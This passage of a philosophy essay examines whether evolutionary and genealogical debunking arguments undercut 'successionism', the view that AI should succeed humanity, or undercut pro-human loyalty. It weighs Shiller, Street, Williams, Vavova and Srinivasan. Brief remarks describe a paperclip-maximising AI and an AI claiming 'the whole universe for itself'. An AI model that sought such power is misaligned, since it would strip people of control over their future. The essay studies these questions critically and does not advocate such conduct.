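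Mogensen and MacAskill also consider whether universal benevolence is suspect because it extends our evolved kindness to relatives and neighbours. They reply that ordinary morality is closer to that evolved kindness, so debunking should undermine it more. Impartial concern does not escape debunking on this view, but it may be undermined less than its rivals, and a successionist can't get much more than that from the evolutionary argument. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, rejects even that, and argues that debunking defeats either both egoism and utilitarianism or neither.

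### Crisp changes his mind

Crisp still holds that egoism, and even special concern for relatives, can resist debunking as well as universal benevolence can. He compares them to arithmetic, which evolution also helps to explain without discrediting it. Singer and de Lazari-Radek's answer was that unreliable arithmetic would not have helped anyone survive, whereas false moral beliefs might have helped a great deal.

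But Crisp, who once defended something like Sidgwick's dualism, now has doubts about self-interest that don't depend on evolution alone. He compares two choices. In the first, both options involve the same injustice, and they differ only in that one produces more happiness. He thinks no reasonable person could deny that this is a reason to choose it. In the second, the options differ only in whether you or another innocent person does better. Here he is less sure that you have any reason to favour yourself, and more inclined to suspect that evolution produced the feeling that you do.

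Crisp imagines visiting two planets, one whose inhabitants are willing to throw away something valuable for no reason, and another whose inhabitants are completely unselfish and give no weight to the fact that a benefit would be their own. He doubts the rationality of the wasteful people more than that of the unselfish people. He adds that egoism needs a self that lasts through time, and he has become more sympathetic to the Buddhist view that there is no such thing, only moments of consciousness.

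A successionist can transfer only some of this argument from individuals to species. People can care about the future of humanity without believing in lasting selves, so Crisp's doubts about the self don't undermine their attitude. His first choice also assumes that everything except the amount of happiness is equal. Most pro-human people could agree with him about such cases but deny that replacing humanity is one of them, because it also involves who decides, who loses out and what people have promised each other. The second choice does present some difficulty for them. If two futures differ only in that humans flourish in one and equally happy machines flourish in the other, preferring the human future looks rather like preferring oneself. Even then, Crisp's argument would give us no reason to prefer the machines.

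Crisp also does not claim to have settled the matter. He thinks that philosophers who disagree and are equally well placed should each suspend judgement, even though their own views will still seem true to them.

### Replacing humans with happier minds

None of these philosophers was arguing about AI successors, so applying their conclusions to successionism is an inference. The result depends on whether successionists care about the welfare of digital minds or about something else, such as intelligence.

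Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues from welfare. Shiller assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, and that we can leave out our faults. Our bodies ache and decline, we want things we can't have, and we are cruel to each other. Land, energy and materials are limited, and artificial creatures might use them to live much better lives than ours. Shiller also relies on the principle that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if this changes who those generations are. He needs this principle because universal benevolence tells us how to weigh the interests of different individuals, but not whether to create new ones.

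Shiller therefore thinks that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" to do, though not by force or suicide. Each human generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last people would have their artificial progeny for company. He understands why we are attached to our own species, but doesn't believe anyone can find a "weighty justification" for this.

A successionist who tries to discredit our loyalty to humanity by pointing to its evolutionary origin faces Kahane's dilemma. Shiller imagines artificial creatures who feel joy, fall in love and stay healthy for ever, and he thinks their lives would go better than ours partly because they would avoid pain, ageing and death. Evolution explains why we think of these things as good or bad better than it explains loyalty to a species of eight billion. If an evolutionary origin discredits that loyalty, it also discredits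 our grounds for thinking that the creatures' lives would be better than ours. If it doesn't, the successionist needs a different objection to the loyalty.

Shiller's argument works without the addition, because he can ask for a justification and observe that nobody has given one. But we can't give much justification for the belief that pain is bad either, beyond saying that it seems obvious. His one advantage is that he argues from common ground. His opponents also believe that pain is bad, while he does not share their belief that humanity should continue. But that advantage comes from what the two sides agree about, not from how they came to believe it.

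### Replacing humans with more intelligent ones

Other successionists care less about how the successors feel. The introduction to *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, an interview with Joe Carlsmith on Faggella's podcast, raises the question of what "the trajectory of intelligence beyond humanity" should be. Some effective accelerationists measure progress by how much energy a civilisation can use. *Passing The Torch* (2025), a blog post, argues that AI dominance may be preferable to human continuity if knowledge is what matters most. Pure mathematics, cosmology, philosophy and archaeology depend on spare wealth and curiosity, which human societies have had only for short periods, whereas an AI could pursue them with endless patience.

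Views like these do not depend on pain being bad, so Kahane's dilemma does not apply to them. They resemble the strange theories he expects to remain after we discard everything evolution can explain, since an ancestor who cared more about the complexity of the universe than about food and children would have had few descendants.

However, these views can't borrow the defence of universal benevolence, because ranking minds by their intelligence doesn't count them equally. Singer and de Lazari-Radek allow that the principle leaves open what is good. If only autonomous action by moral agents had value, they write, the principle would require concern only for moral agents. So a successionist could combine equal concern with the theory that intelligence makes a life good. But the successionist's case would then depend entirely on that theory, which needs support of its own.

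Evolution may be more relevant to impartial concern than it first appears. Mogensen and MacAskill argue that debunking should make us more confident in an unusual theory of the good life only if the theory already seemed plausible apart from its conflict with the beliefs we have given up. Hardly anyone thinks it good in itself to have an odd number of hairs on the left shin, and the fact that evolution never shaped our opinions on that subject doesn't make the claim more credible. The idea that knowledge or beauty is the greatest good does have some appeal, but only because we value knowledge and beauty. It is easy to see why natural selection would make us value them, since people who know more about their surroundings, for example, live longer.

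Intelligence and energy seem to be in the same position. The idea that a star-spanning civilisation is magnificent appeals to people who admire cleverness and power, and our ancestors had good reason to admire clever and powerful allies. If that admiration makes the view attractive, evolution partly explains the view after all. Without that admiration, it is hard to say why using more energy should be good, any more than having an odd number of hairs should be.

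That still doesn't explain why anyone would value intelligence above human survival. Evolved beliefs tend to be widespread, but this one is held by a small number of people, many of them connected with the industry that is now trying to build intelligent machines, which suggests a more local cause. Kahane notes that strange views which evolution can't explain may have other off-track causes, such as serving some social function. This theory gives the highest value to what its supporters are good at and known for, and it makes their work the most important thing that has ever happened. Holding such a view could also bring someone status in a small circle like Faggella's symposium, which Vox reports was by invitation only.

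No one has tested this explanation, and like other status explanations of successionism it doesn't account for the first believers. A local origin doesn't discredit a view either. A few dozen physicists in Europe worked out quantum mechanics in the 1920s, and their ambitions don't count against it, but other people could repeat their experiments. There is no experiment to show that intelligence matters more than the people who have it, and this view also does badly on de Lazari-Radek and Singer's condition of independent agreement. Philosophers in many traditions have praised contemplation, though usually as the best life for a person, not as a reason for people to let something that contemplates better replace them.

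So people who value intelligence or energy above all probably avoid the evolutionary argument only in part, and they also face cultural and status explanations that apply less obviously to Shiller. They can improve their position by admitting that experience also matters. In Alexander's darker story, the machine that turns the galaxy into paperclips is highly intelligent, builds on an enormous scale and presumably uses a lot of energy, but it feels nothing. Successionists who would be content with that future are relying on an intuition that very few people share. Those who recoil from it because nobody would be there to enjoy it are relying on beliefs about what makes experience good or bad, and must then answer Kahane like everyone else.

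## Can a preference for humanity be debunked at all?

Kahane's dilemma about pain, like the other debunking arguments so far, concerns people who think they have found a truth about what is good. Not everyone who wants a human future thinks that. Suppose Pam, who saw the kangaroo, loves her sister more than she loves strangers, and a friend explains that natural selection favoured people who loved their siblings. Pam had to stop trusting her belief in the kangaroo because it was a belief about what was in her kitchen. But her love isn't a belief about anything, so she can accept her friend's explanation and go on loving her sister.

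If people's wish for humanity to continue is like Pam's love for her sister, tracing it to tribal instinct gives them no reason to drop it. Someone who says that humans should steer the future may be expressing such a wish. But they may also mean that a future run by humans would be better regardless of how anyone feels about it, and a debunker can attack that claim. How much this difference matters depends on whether there are any truths about what is better that don't depend on how people feel.

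### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues against realists about value, who think that some things are good or bad independently of all our attitudes, including those we would have after careful reflection. Natural selection has greatly influenced these attitudes. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that the situation called for killing other men's children, and our considered moral views would probably be different. Realists have to explain how this influence relates to the truth about value, and Street thinks neither possible answer works.

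One answer is that natural selection's influence on our values has no relation to the evaluative truths that realists believe in. In that case, our values would match those truths only by luck. A realist may reply that we can correct our values by reasoning about them. Street answers that we can only test some value judgements against others, so if most of them are mistaken, we would be relying on mistaken judgements to correct the rest.

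The other answer is that natural selection made us good at recognising truths about value because recognising them helped our ancestors survive. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a rival. On the rival account, people who felt they should return favours did well because the feeling led them to do something useful, much as a reflex makes you pull your hand away from a hot surface. This account explains why the feeling spread, whether or not we ought to return favours. Street finds it simpler and clearer than the realist's explanation, and better at accounting for the particular judgements people make.

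Street therefore gives up realism and holds that value depends on our attitudes. On one such view, you have a reason to do something if you would still think so after testing all your value judgements against one another. This view leaves no coincidence to explain. Evolution made us hate breaking our bones, and because that hatred survives the testing, breaking them is bad for us.

Some philosophers think realists can escape the dilemma. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that we evolved to recognise moral truths and argues that the three main objections to it fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that the dilemma poses no new problem for realists. As Kahane explains the argument, if pain is bad, we can see why evolution would have led us to the truth about it without selecting for true beliefs. If pain isn't bad, we are seriously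 mistaken about value whatever evolution did. This argument may save realism, but it does not establish whether pain is bad.

Street adds that the problem isn't unique to evolution. Any cause of our value judgements would raise it if its influence was wide enough to make most of them doubtful and the best explanation of that influence didn't involve truths about value. The pressures Kulveit describes don't meet the first condition. An engineer's discomfort about building AI might distort their view of AI successors, but it wouldn't affect most of their other values. A realist could accept that this view was suspect and check it against those other values.

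### What happens to impartiality

Giving up realism protects partiality as well as the belief that pain is bad. Kahane points out that if moral truth is built from our attitudes, it is built partly from the feelings that make most people reject utilitarianism, such as the feeling that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Strict impartiality would still be possible, but it would be very hard to defend.

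Kahane says utilitarians can either keep realism and universal benevolence but give up the belief that pain is bad, or keep that belief and give up the other two. He expects many people to find the second option far more attractive, and wonders whether de Lazari-Radek and Singer might too. Singer once told Kahane that he would be inclined to accept some form of antirealism if the evolutionary argument against realism could not be resisted.

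This choice is harder for successionists who argue from impartial concern than for people who are attached to humanity. On a view like Street's, people who still want a human future after careful reflection have a reason to pursue one, and need not show that it is better from everyone's point of view. A successionist would have to show that people's existing attitudes support letting machines replace them. Some people do have such attitudes, and under antirealism they have reasons too. Faggella could then have good reason to help build a successor while his neighbours had good reason to stop him, and neither side need be mistaken.

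Antirealism doesn't protect every pro-human attitude equally, though. Street describes a man who thinks he has a reason to treat people worse because they belong to an out-group. He is mistaken if he would drop that judgement after comparing it with his other values. Similarly, someone who condemns racism and cruelty might find that they could not defend ignoring a conscious machine's pain. They could give up that indifference and still want humanity to continue.

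### Siding with humans

The best-known defence of bare loyalty to our species is Bernard Williams's *The Human Prejudice* (2008). Williams thinks that when we put humans first, we need only mean that they are "more important to us". Critics of speciesism often assume that people who put humans first must think humans are especially important in the universe, as many Renaissance thinkers did. But Williams thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which anything could be important or unimportant.

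This also counts against some successionists. According to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, they see AI as "the next step in cosmic evolution". If they mean that the universe would in some sense be better off with machines, they are making the same mistake as people who once thought the universe had a special interest in humans. Saying that intelligence or culture is simply better doesn't help their case. Williams remarks that if any evolutionary development is spectacular, it is the proliferation of insects, yet we use insecticides. He thinks we rank culture above what insects do because culture matters to us.

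But rejecting the cosmic point of view doesn't show that humans should come first. According to the course notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, people who deny that humans are more important are also judging from a human point of view, since it is the only one they have. A successionist can say that intelligent machines matter more to them without claiming that the machines matter more to the universe.

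Williams sees one difference between loyalty to humans and racism. When racists and sexists had to justify themselves, they usually gave further reasons, such as the supposed intellectual weakness of black people or women. These reasons were false, and people believed them because doing so helped to keep racism and sexism going. But "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason by itself. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how clever they are. Williams admits that this doesn't prove that loyalty to humans isn't a prejudice. Still, it means that a debunker may find no false justification to expose.

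*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) defends Williams against Julian Savulescu and Peter Singer. Savulescu objects that racists could also treat race as a basic reason and offer no justification. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these prejudices have usually worked, not how they must work. That is a fair reading of Williams, but Savulescu's point still matters because, if a racist who offered no justification would be just as wrong, the lack of one cannot be what makes loyalty to humans acceptable.

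Williams tests our loyalty to our species by imagining aliens who are wiser than we are and who conclude that the universe would be better without our prejudices, or without us. He compares people who resist the aliens to a group defending its culture against outsiders who want to absorb it, and says that this loyalty is an ethical idea we already have. Singer replied in 2009 that it is far-fetched to imagine a fair and well-informed judge finding that getting rid of us was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. But if that were so, he wrote, we should reject the tribal instinct and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right."

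Savulescu answers that self-interest could justify fighting back even if morality did not. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams asked whether people who reject loyalty to humans have any *moral* grounds for resisting. Savulescu also writes that we might have reason to create "vastly superior lives" rather than continue the human line, which brings him close to successionism.

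Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, objects that having a concept of loyalty to our species doesn't show that such loyalty is good, since the concept may be left over from outdated ways of thinking. He is right that Williams gives no independent justification for this loyalty. But when Hopster tests speciesism against fairness and non-discrimination, he too appeals to values people already hold. Williams and Hopster therefore disagree about which of our values should give way, and knowing that loyalty evolved does not settle their disagreement.

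Hopster suggests a better reason for preserving humanity. Humans have accumulated knowledge over many generations and built schools, hospitals and scientific institutions, so our species may be more worth preserving than others. This is a good reply to someone who thinks sea turtles deserve equal protection, but it is much weaker against a successionist, because AI systems learn from what humans have written and might add to it faster than we could. Anyone who argues that humanity deserves to survive because of its achievements has to consider whether something else might achieve more.

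The group we are loyal to may also be less fixed than it seems. In one of Savulescu's examples, we discover that half the human population is based on silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't mind much, and Savulescu concludes that species membership doesn't matter to us. Grau replies that we would still count these people as human, because the everyday idea of a human being doesn't depend on a genetic code. But if carbon isn't essential, an AI might one day live among us in a way that led loyal people to count it as one of their own. They could then accept such an AI as a successor without being any less loyal.

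### The forest and the plastic plants

One critic of successionism defends attachment to humanity with a parable. A man walking in a forest meets a stranger who offers to replace the forest with a far better one made of plastic plants and drones. The stranger asks what he likes about real plants, and he says that they grow, smell nice, have bugs living in them and rustle in the wind. The stranger promises artificial plants with more of each quality, and calls him backward for refusing. The critic argues that we can't describe what we value completely enough to safely maximise whatever fits the description and discard everything else. If you say that complexity is what matters, for instance, you may find that, by one mathematical measure, random noise is the most complex thing there is.

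A reader replied that plastic plants are obviously worse, and that the critic should try harder to imagine a better forest. It might have trees as tall as redwoods with natural handholds for climbing, peaches and walnuts growing overhead, glowing mushrooms to light the paths, and no ticks. The reader also noted that today's forests are not in their original state, as loggers have been through 96% of the old-growth redwood forests on the American West Coast. The reader wouldn't want to replace every forest, but would be delighted if the imagined one existed somewhere.

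The reply shows that the parable can't rule out every improvement, but the critic's warning still has some force. The imagined forest sounds appealing because it has so much of what people already love about forests. The reader treats AI successors the same way, suggesting that in fifty years someone might find a future version of the chatbot Claude so compassionate, poetic and intelligent that they would choose it as their descendant instead of having children. This person would be acting on ordinary affection, without any theory about maximising intelligence.

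The critic also argues that people may protect themselves and their own line of descent without first proving that they deserve to survive. On this view, people need no justification for their goals and may resist replacement even if somebody "proved" that something else would be better. If this is right, debunking cannot undermine such a goal, because its holder never claimed that it was true.

The same reader pointed out that other people could claim this permission too. The founders of AI companies could use it to protect their businesses and worldview and ignore the critic's arguments, and an AI could use it to claim the whole universe for itself. The critic could reply that permission to defend what you have doesn't include permission to take what belongs to others. But the reader had already noted that humans might lose power gradually without anyone violating their property rights.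 The critic would then need a rule about whose goals should give way. People who lose out under that rule can reasonably ask for a justification, and the critic's preference alone doesn't provide one.

Another reader did not share the loyalty. They felt no more attached to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, and expected neither to have values similar to their own. When somebody asked whether they would toss a coin to decide between having a baby and a robot, they answered that they didn't plan to have children, and that they didn't think existing robots were conscious or generally superior to babies. The critic can hope that this reader will come to feel differently, but cannot show that the reader has overlooked a fact about who their family is.

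Loyalty to humans is even less useful for persuading machines. *Epistle to the Successor* (Chakrabarti, 2025) updates a letter by James D. Miller and others that gives future AI systems reasons to preserve humanity. The reasons are meant not to be human-centred, because an AI might not care that humans are *our* species. The letter therefore has to appeal to something an AI might value too.

### Can successionists make the same retreat?

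A successionist could also stop claiming that AI successors would be better and say only that they want them. That preference would then be no easier to debunk than loyalty to humans, since both would be matters of taste.

But most successionists could then no longer make the claims they wanted to make. Shiller argues that replacing ourselves would be right, and the people at Faggella's symposium believed that AIs could become our moral superiors. These are claims about what everyone has reason to accept. If they express only a taste, they give other people no more reason to welcome successors than one person's love of opera gives the neighbours a reason to attend. The milder view that replacement would be "no loss" is also a claim, and it is false by the values of someone loyal to humanity.

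Pro-human people also face a problem, because loyalty to humanity gives a successionist no reason to agree with them. Their problem is smaller because many people already share their preference, and because they aren't asking anyone to accept being replaced, which matters even apart from any right that people now alive have to refuse. The easiest successionist preference to defend is a modest one, such as wanting an AI as one's own heir. That asks nothing of anyone else, whereas replacing all humans with AI would need everyone to go along with it.

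### What can still be wrong with a preference

A preference can be mistaken even if it isn't a claim, because it often rests on a belief that may be false. Someone might want AI successors because they think the machines would be happy, or want humans to stay in charge because they think machines can't suffer. Savulescu objects that, on Williams's view, a parent who didn't care about their child would have no reason to care. Grau replies that Williams counted a person's loyalties, emotional reactions and projects among the sources of their reasons, and accepted that imagination and careful thought can change what a person wants. So a parent who doesn't care now may still have a reason to care, if sound thinking could lead them to.

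Ordinary debunking can therefore weaken a preference by casting doubt on the beliefs that support it. People play down the minds of animals bound for slaughter. If people who profit from AI systems similarly denied that the systems had feelings, any preference that depended on that denial would be less justified. The same would be true of an engineer's wish for successors if it rested on a comforting belief that the successors would be kind.

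Manipulation is another possible fault. In a version of Williams's story that Grau thinks Savulescu neglects, the aliens kill no one but painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Afterwards we might be perfectly content with their rule. The critic who told the forest parable similarly argues that someone forced to take enough fentanyl may come to choose it, but that this doesn't show they should have started. Both sides need to consider manipulation, because chatbots that claim to be conscious could lead users to favour AI successors, and chatbots that deny it could have the opposite effect.

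An antirealist can still object to manipulation. On Street's view, what is valuable for us depends on our attitudes, however we came to have them, and these include attitudes about where our desires come from. Most people would be dismayed to learn that a company had given them a desire in order to sell them something, and many would then try to get rid of it. Few people feel that way on learning that evolution made them love their children. So a preference's origin can count against it if the person would disown the preference after learning where it came from. By this test, someone who found that their dislike of AIs came from the same impulse as racism might well disown it, but they would have less reason to disown their affection for humanity.

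The third fault is adaptation to what seems inevitable. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they were sour anyway. Someone who believes that nothing can stop AI from taking over might similarly start to find the prospect attractive, and Kulveit lists this pressure among the causes of successionism. One test is whether they would still want AI successors if they learned that humans could easily stay in charge. The laboratory employee who spoke to Teslo had accepted the forecast without changing their preference. Pro-human people may have adapted too, since nobody has lived in a world that humans didn't run. They can ask whether they would choose human rule if they were used to something else, though it is hard to be confident of the answer.

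Queloz (2023), in *Debunking Concepts*, describes criticising a concept by asking who needed it, what for, and who benefits from its use. This criticism, which Queloz calls ethical debunking, doesn't depend on false beliefs. Queloz warns that treating every objectionable idea as a factual mistake can be a way to avoid the ethical question. The phrase "worthy successor", for instance, makes replacing humanity sound like an honourable inheritance, which suits people who want to build the successor. Talk of "humanity" can likewise suit whoever gets to speak for it. But Queloz adds that a concept's current effects may differ from those that first made it useful, so showing that its inventor was self-interested isn't enough to discredit it.

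### Which versions remain exposed

Genealogical debunking can still be used against the pro-human claim that humans objectively matter more, and against the claim that everyone, including people who feel no loyalty to humanity, ought to want a human future. It cannot be used against people who simply want humanity to continue, unless their wish depends on a false belief or on an influence they would reject. Alexander justifies fighting the alien fleet by appealing to rights. This is a moral claim, so it is also open to debunking, though not easily by pointing to tribal instinct.

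Debunking arguments also apply to successionists who argue that AI successors would be better than humans, or no worse, because they are making a claim rather than only stating a preference. This group includes Shiller, Faggella and nearly everyone else who argues for the view in public. Successionists who would merely like to leave the world to machines aren't open to debunking in this way. Both camps therefore include some people who can be debunked and some who can't, but more of the pro-human camp can't be, because wanting one's own kind to continue is a common wish that people can have without any theory. Kulveit can't take full advantage of this, because if he relied on loyalty alone he would have to stop calling successionism false, though he could still call it dangerous to what he loves.

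## If both attitudes are debunked, what may anyone still believe?

Suppose both explanations succeed, so that tribal instinct explains the belief that humans ought to steer the future as fully as relief from guilt explains the belief that AI successors would be no loss. This doesn't threaten people who merely want a human future, but it seems to undermine anyone who claims that one future would be better than the other. Both sides could resume their argument where they left it, since neither has gained an advantage. Or both could suspend judgment, since neither has any reason left to trust its belief.

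### Resuming the argument

De Lazari-Radek and Singer gave the first response about theories of well-being, and Kahane objected that debunking would leave no reasons to go back to. In his example, the followers of a cult disagree about why their leader is great, then discover that they admire him only because they were all brainwashed. They should conclude that they have no reason to think him great in any way, not that they may carry on arguing because everyone's opinion is equally unreliable.

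De Lazari-Radek and Singer disagree with Kahane about what a debunking explanation does to a belief. They treat it like a ten-second penalty given to every runner in a race, which leaves the order of finish unchanged. Kahane treats it like the discovery that the stopwatch was broken, after which the judges no longer know the order. His view seems right for an undercutting defeater. But he allows that believers could find another source of justification. The judges could look for a film of the finish, and the followers could look into what their leader has done with their donations.

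The two camps may therefore resume their argument about AI only to the extent that the explanations leave some of their beliefs undebunked. Brainwashing gave the cult's followers both the opinions that divided them and their shared assumption that the leader was great. Tribal instinct and guilt may explain why people disagree about AI successors, but they don't explain why nearly everyone in both camps thinks agony is bad. If only these two explanations succeed, the camps can go on arguing from their shared beliefs, though each must stop relying on the feelings that have been debunked. If evolution debunks the shared beliefs too, the camps, like the cult's followers, have no shared beliefs left to argue from.

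### Does debunking on this scale defeat itself?

A principle strong enough to discredit that much may also discredit itself. Srinivasan (2015), in *The Archimedean Urge*, examines five ways of using the history of our philosophical beliefs to argue that we should not hold them, including the appeals to insensitivity and unsafety. Each needs a premise about knowledge or justification, and people's opinions about such premises also have histories.

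One premise used in debunking arguments is that we know something only if we would not have believed it had it been false. According to a study that Srinivasan cites, Westerners are likelier than South Asians to accept brain-in-a-vat arguments, which get much of their force from this idea. Training also seems to matter. In a survey of philosophers, 22.6% of undergraduates leaned towards scepticism about the external world, compared with 7.1% of people with doctorates or faculty posts. So a Westerner who finds the premise convincing might have found it convincing even if it were false. If so, by the premise's own standard, she doesn't know that it is true. The argument from unsafety has the same problem. It requires us to abandon a judgment whenever we have strong evidence that our method could easily have led us to the opposite one. Srinivasan remarks that people's willingness to accept this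 requirement probably depends a good deal on whether they studied philosophy at Oxford in the early 21st century.

Debunkers sometimes reply that they are relying on science, not philosophical intuition. She doubts this, because no scientist has ever tested claims this specific. The psychologists who gave people dried beef learned something about how meat-eaters think, but not that a belief with such a history is unjustified.

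*Self-Undermining Skepticisms* (2015), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, uses similar reasoning to defend moral realism. It argues against the principle that we should give up a belief if its causes are insensitive to the truth and we have no independent grounds for thinking it reliable. People can deny this principle without contradicting themselves, its truth makes no causal difference to the world, and nothing independent suggests that our opinions about it are reliable. So anyone who follows the principle should stop believing it.

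A commenter replied that anyone who uses this defence must be willing to live without debunking, and gave the example of a man in a pizza queue who said he had seen in a vision that the world was about to end. If debunking is never legitimate, it shouldn't count against him that he was on meth at the time. The blogger largely accepted this, arguing that we should disbelieve the man because the world is very unlikely to end tomorrow and visions are poor evidence that it will, and that the drug is "neither here nor there". But it is hard to explain why visions are poor evidence without mentioning how people come to have them. The appeal to what is likely also helps less in ethics, because we have long experience of the world not ending but no comparable record of which beings turned out to matter.

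Srinivasan doesn't think that self-defeat lets us dismiss the debunker either. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus argued from premises his opponents accepted, whether or not he accepted them himself, to show that those premises left them with no knowledge. A reader who feels that an engineer shouldn't trust a view that lets him sleep at night already accepts some premise of this kind. If that premise also threatens the reader's other beliefs, the reader has to deal with that, whether or not any debunker accepts the premise.

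One way out, which she explores without endorsing, is to accept that moral knowledge depends partly on luck. People who had maths lessons can know things about calculus that others can't, and perhaps some people likewise had the upbringing that leads to true beliefs about value. Many find this distasteful, since it divides humanity into those in a position to know and the rest. She answers that lucky people needn't be praiseworthy. The idea is of little use in our dispute, though, because both sides can claim to be the lucky ones, pro-human people for inheriting the right instincts and successionists for falling in with people who had outgrown them.

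### A more modest requirement

Debunkers may not need such strong principles. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) begins with White's belief that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes and supports the belief, so finding a belief's cause does not in itself threaten the belief.

The troubling causes of a belief are those that have no bearing on whether it is true. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. Cohen later noticed that people of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic truths, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. Those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same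 arguments.

According to Vavova, White thinks this discovery is worrying only because it reveals that other intelligent people disagree. He is suspicious of any demand that we show our reasoning has reached the truth without relying on that reasoning. Sceptics about the external world make the same demand, and nobody can meet it, so he concludes that we must sometimes trust our reasoning without independent support.

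She replies that disagreement can't be the whole explanation. If a dictator had brainwashed everybody into the same opinion, nobody would disagree, but anyone who found out would still have reason to worry. The same goes for a tribal instinct that everyone shares, so the pro-human side can't defend its view just by pointing out that most people agree with it.

Vavova's own proposal rests on an imagined experiment. As a participant, you read some data on whether pets help chronically ill old people and find it compelling. The experimenters then tell you that they showed half the participants subliminal images to make them read the data this way. The images worked on everyone who saw them, and the experimenters can't tell you whether you were in that half. You can't reply that pet therapy obviously works, that you believe it works, and that you must therefore have been in the half who saw no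 images. The experimenters can reasonably dismiss the idea that somebody has primed them, since they have no evidence of it, but you have learned that there is about an even chance that you were primed.

She concludes that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief in question or your arguments for it. She rejects the sceptic's stronger principle, which would require you to revise a belief unless you had good independent reason to think you were *not* mistaken. To judge whether you are mistaken, you have to take other beliefs for granted, and you can't do that if the sceptic questions all of them.

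The stronger principle would require everyone, including both camps, to suspend judgment about nearly everything. Under Vavova's principle, how much confidence each camp should lose depends on the evidence against it. The minimal-group experiments give a pro-human person some reason to suspect her feeling that humans come first, and the studies of meat-eaters give an engineer some reason to suspect a view that eases his conscience. Neither has evidence as strong as a letter from the experimenters. But neither may answer the evidence by repeating the belief. For example, the engineer may not reply that AI successors really will be wonderful and that he was lucky to find work where people can see it.

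Vavova allows people to discount an influence if they have independent evidence that it affected others more than it affected them. If Harvard's leading opponent of the distinction had been a charismatic guru and Oxford's leading defender a bore, Cohen could have worried less. She adds that gurus may have more power in small, concentrated communities. Active successionists form such a community, as do the people who worry most about AI. Someone who has never met either group has less reason to suspect this influence, though tribal instinct could still have affected them.

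The modest principle is also a claim about knowledge, so Srinivasan's challenge applies to it. Ronald Dworkin rejected the principle, and thought that people whose upbringing led them to well-supported beliefs could count themselves lucky. But by the principle's own standard, evidence that philosophers' opinions about it depend on where they studied would only make us somewhat less sure of it. Egeland (2022), in *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation*, goes further and denies that debunkers need any special principle. They can point out that a person's actual reason for a belief is a bad one, as Freud did when he traced belief in God to wishful thinking. Hardly anyone thinks that wishing for something is evidence for it, so a successionist accused of wishful thinking would gain little by asking where his critic learned that it isn't.

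### Assuming some of what is in dispute

Moral realists have another reply, which doesn't depend on self-defeat. They can argue that a process may lead to true beliefs even though the truth plays no part in it, because some third factor connects the beliefs to the truth. David Enoch starts from the assumption that survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good. Evolution pushed our ancestors towards judgments that helped them survive, so those judgments would often have been right. Erik Wielenberg suggests that creatures with certain mental abilities have rights, and that the same abilities lead them to believe that they have rights. Skarsaune likewise argues that if pain is bad, then evolution led us to the truth about it.

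These replies seem to beg the question, because they start from a belief about value when the debunker asked why we should trust such beliefs. Defenders say that we have no alternative, just as we can't show that our eyes are reliable without at some point using them. Kahane leaves this unresolved, since this kind of defence would also protect partiality from debunking.

Both camps can give such a reply. A pro-human person can say that if human survival is good, our ancestors' attachment to their own kind led us to the truth. A successionist can say that if AI systems will be worthy successors, the people who work with them are the most likely to notice, and also happen to have the most guilt to relieve. But a racist can say that if his race matters more, tribal instinct led his ancestors to see it. So besides being consistent, the reply needs some support for its starting assumption other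 than the feeling that the debunker has questioned.

That rule is hard to apply strictly. In one of Srinivasan's cases, you have a friend, Robert, whose judgment you trust as much as your own. You then discover that he thinks homosexuality is immoral. He has no argument, only a strong intuition, and you still agree on every other issue. You would presumably conclude that something has distorted his judgment, perhaps a bigoted upbringing. But your only reason for thinking that his judgment is distorted rather than yours is that homosexuality isn't immoral, which is the point in dispute. If you may reason this way about Robert, we need to know when else people may do so.

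Debunkers of the pro-human attitude face the same question, because when they object that tribalism has produced racism, they rely on the moral belief that racism is wrong. A debunker who uses evolution to argue against moral beliefs in general, and then objects to tribalism because it has produced racism, is relying on a belief he has already rejected.

A debunker with narrower aims can keep the belief that racism is wrong. That belief doesn't depend on any view about humans and machines, so it meets Vavova's test of independence, and many of the factual claims that racists made in their own defence have turned out to be false. The pro-human person may ask why her opponent can rely on this belief when she can't rely on her conviction that a child matters more than any machine. The fairest answer is that they both accept that racism is wrong, but he doesn't share her conviction about the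 child.

Debunkers could avoid moral premises altogether by pointing to mistakes about facts. Football supporters see fouls that the video doesn't show, and smokers can talk themselves into thinking that cigarettes won't hurt them. Such mistakes count against tribalism and wishful thinking, but they show only that these processes mislead people about facts. Concluding that they also mislead people about which beings matter takes a further step, though a fairly natural one.

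### What is lost and what is kept

Egeland distinguishes two conclusions a debunker might argue for. The first is that a person isn't justified in believing something on the basis they actually have. The second is that they have no good reason to believe it at all. This is more ambitious, because the debunker would have to examine all the person's reasons, not just the one they rely on. Nearly all the explanations offered in the dispute over AI support only the first conclusion.

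An example from Srinivasan shows why the difference matters. Mary tells the truth exactly half the time, and she says that Liz is in Hawaii. If that is all you know, you should think it as likely as not that Liz is there. But if you have just seen Liz in Oxford, Mary's record no longer matters much. Somebody who learns that their view of AI successors came from tribal instinct or a guilty conscience has learned that one source of their view is no more reliable than Mary. They still have to ask whether they have better evidence on the question, as you do when you have seen Liz.

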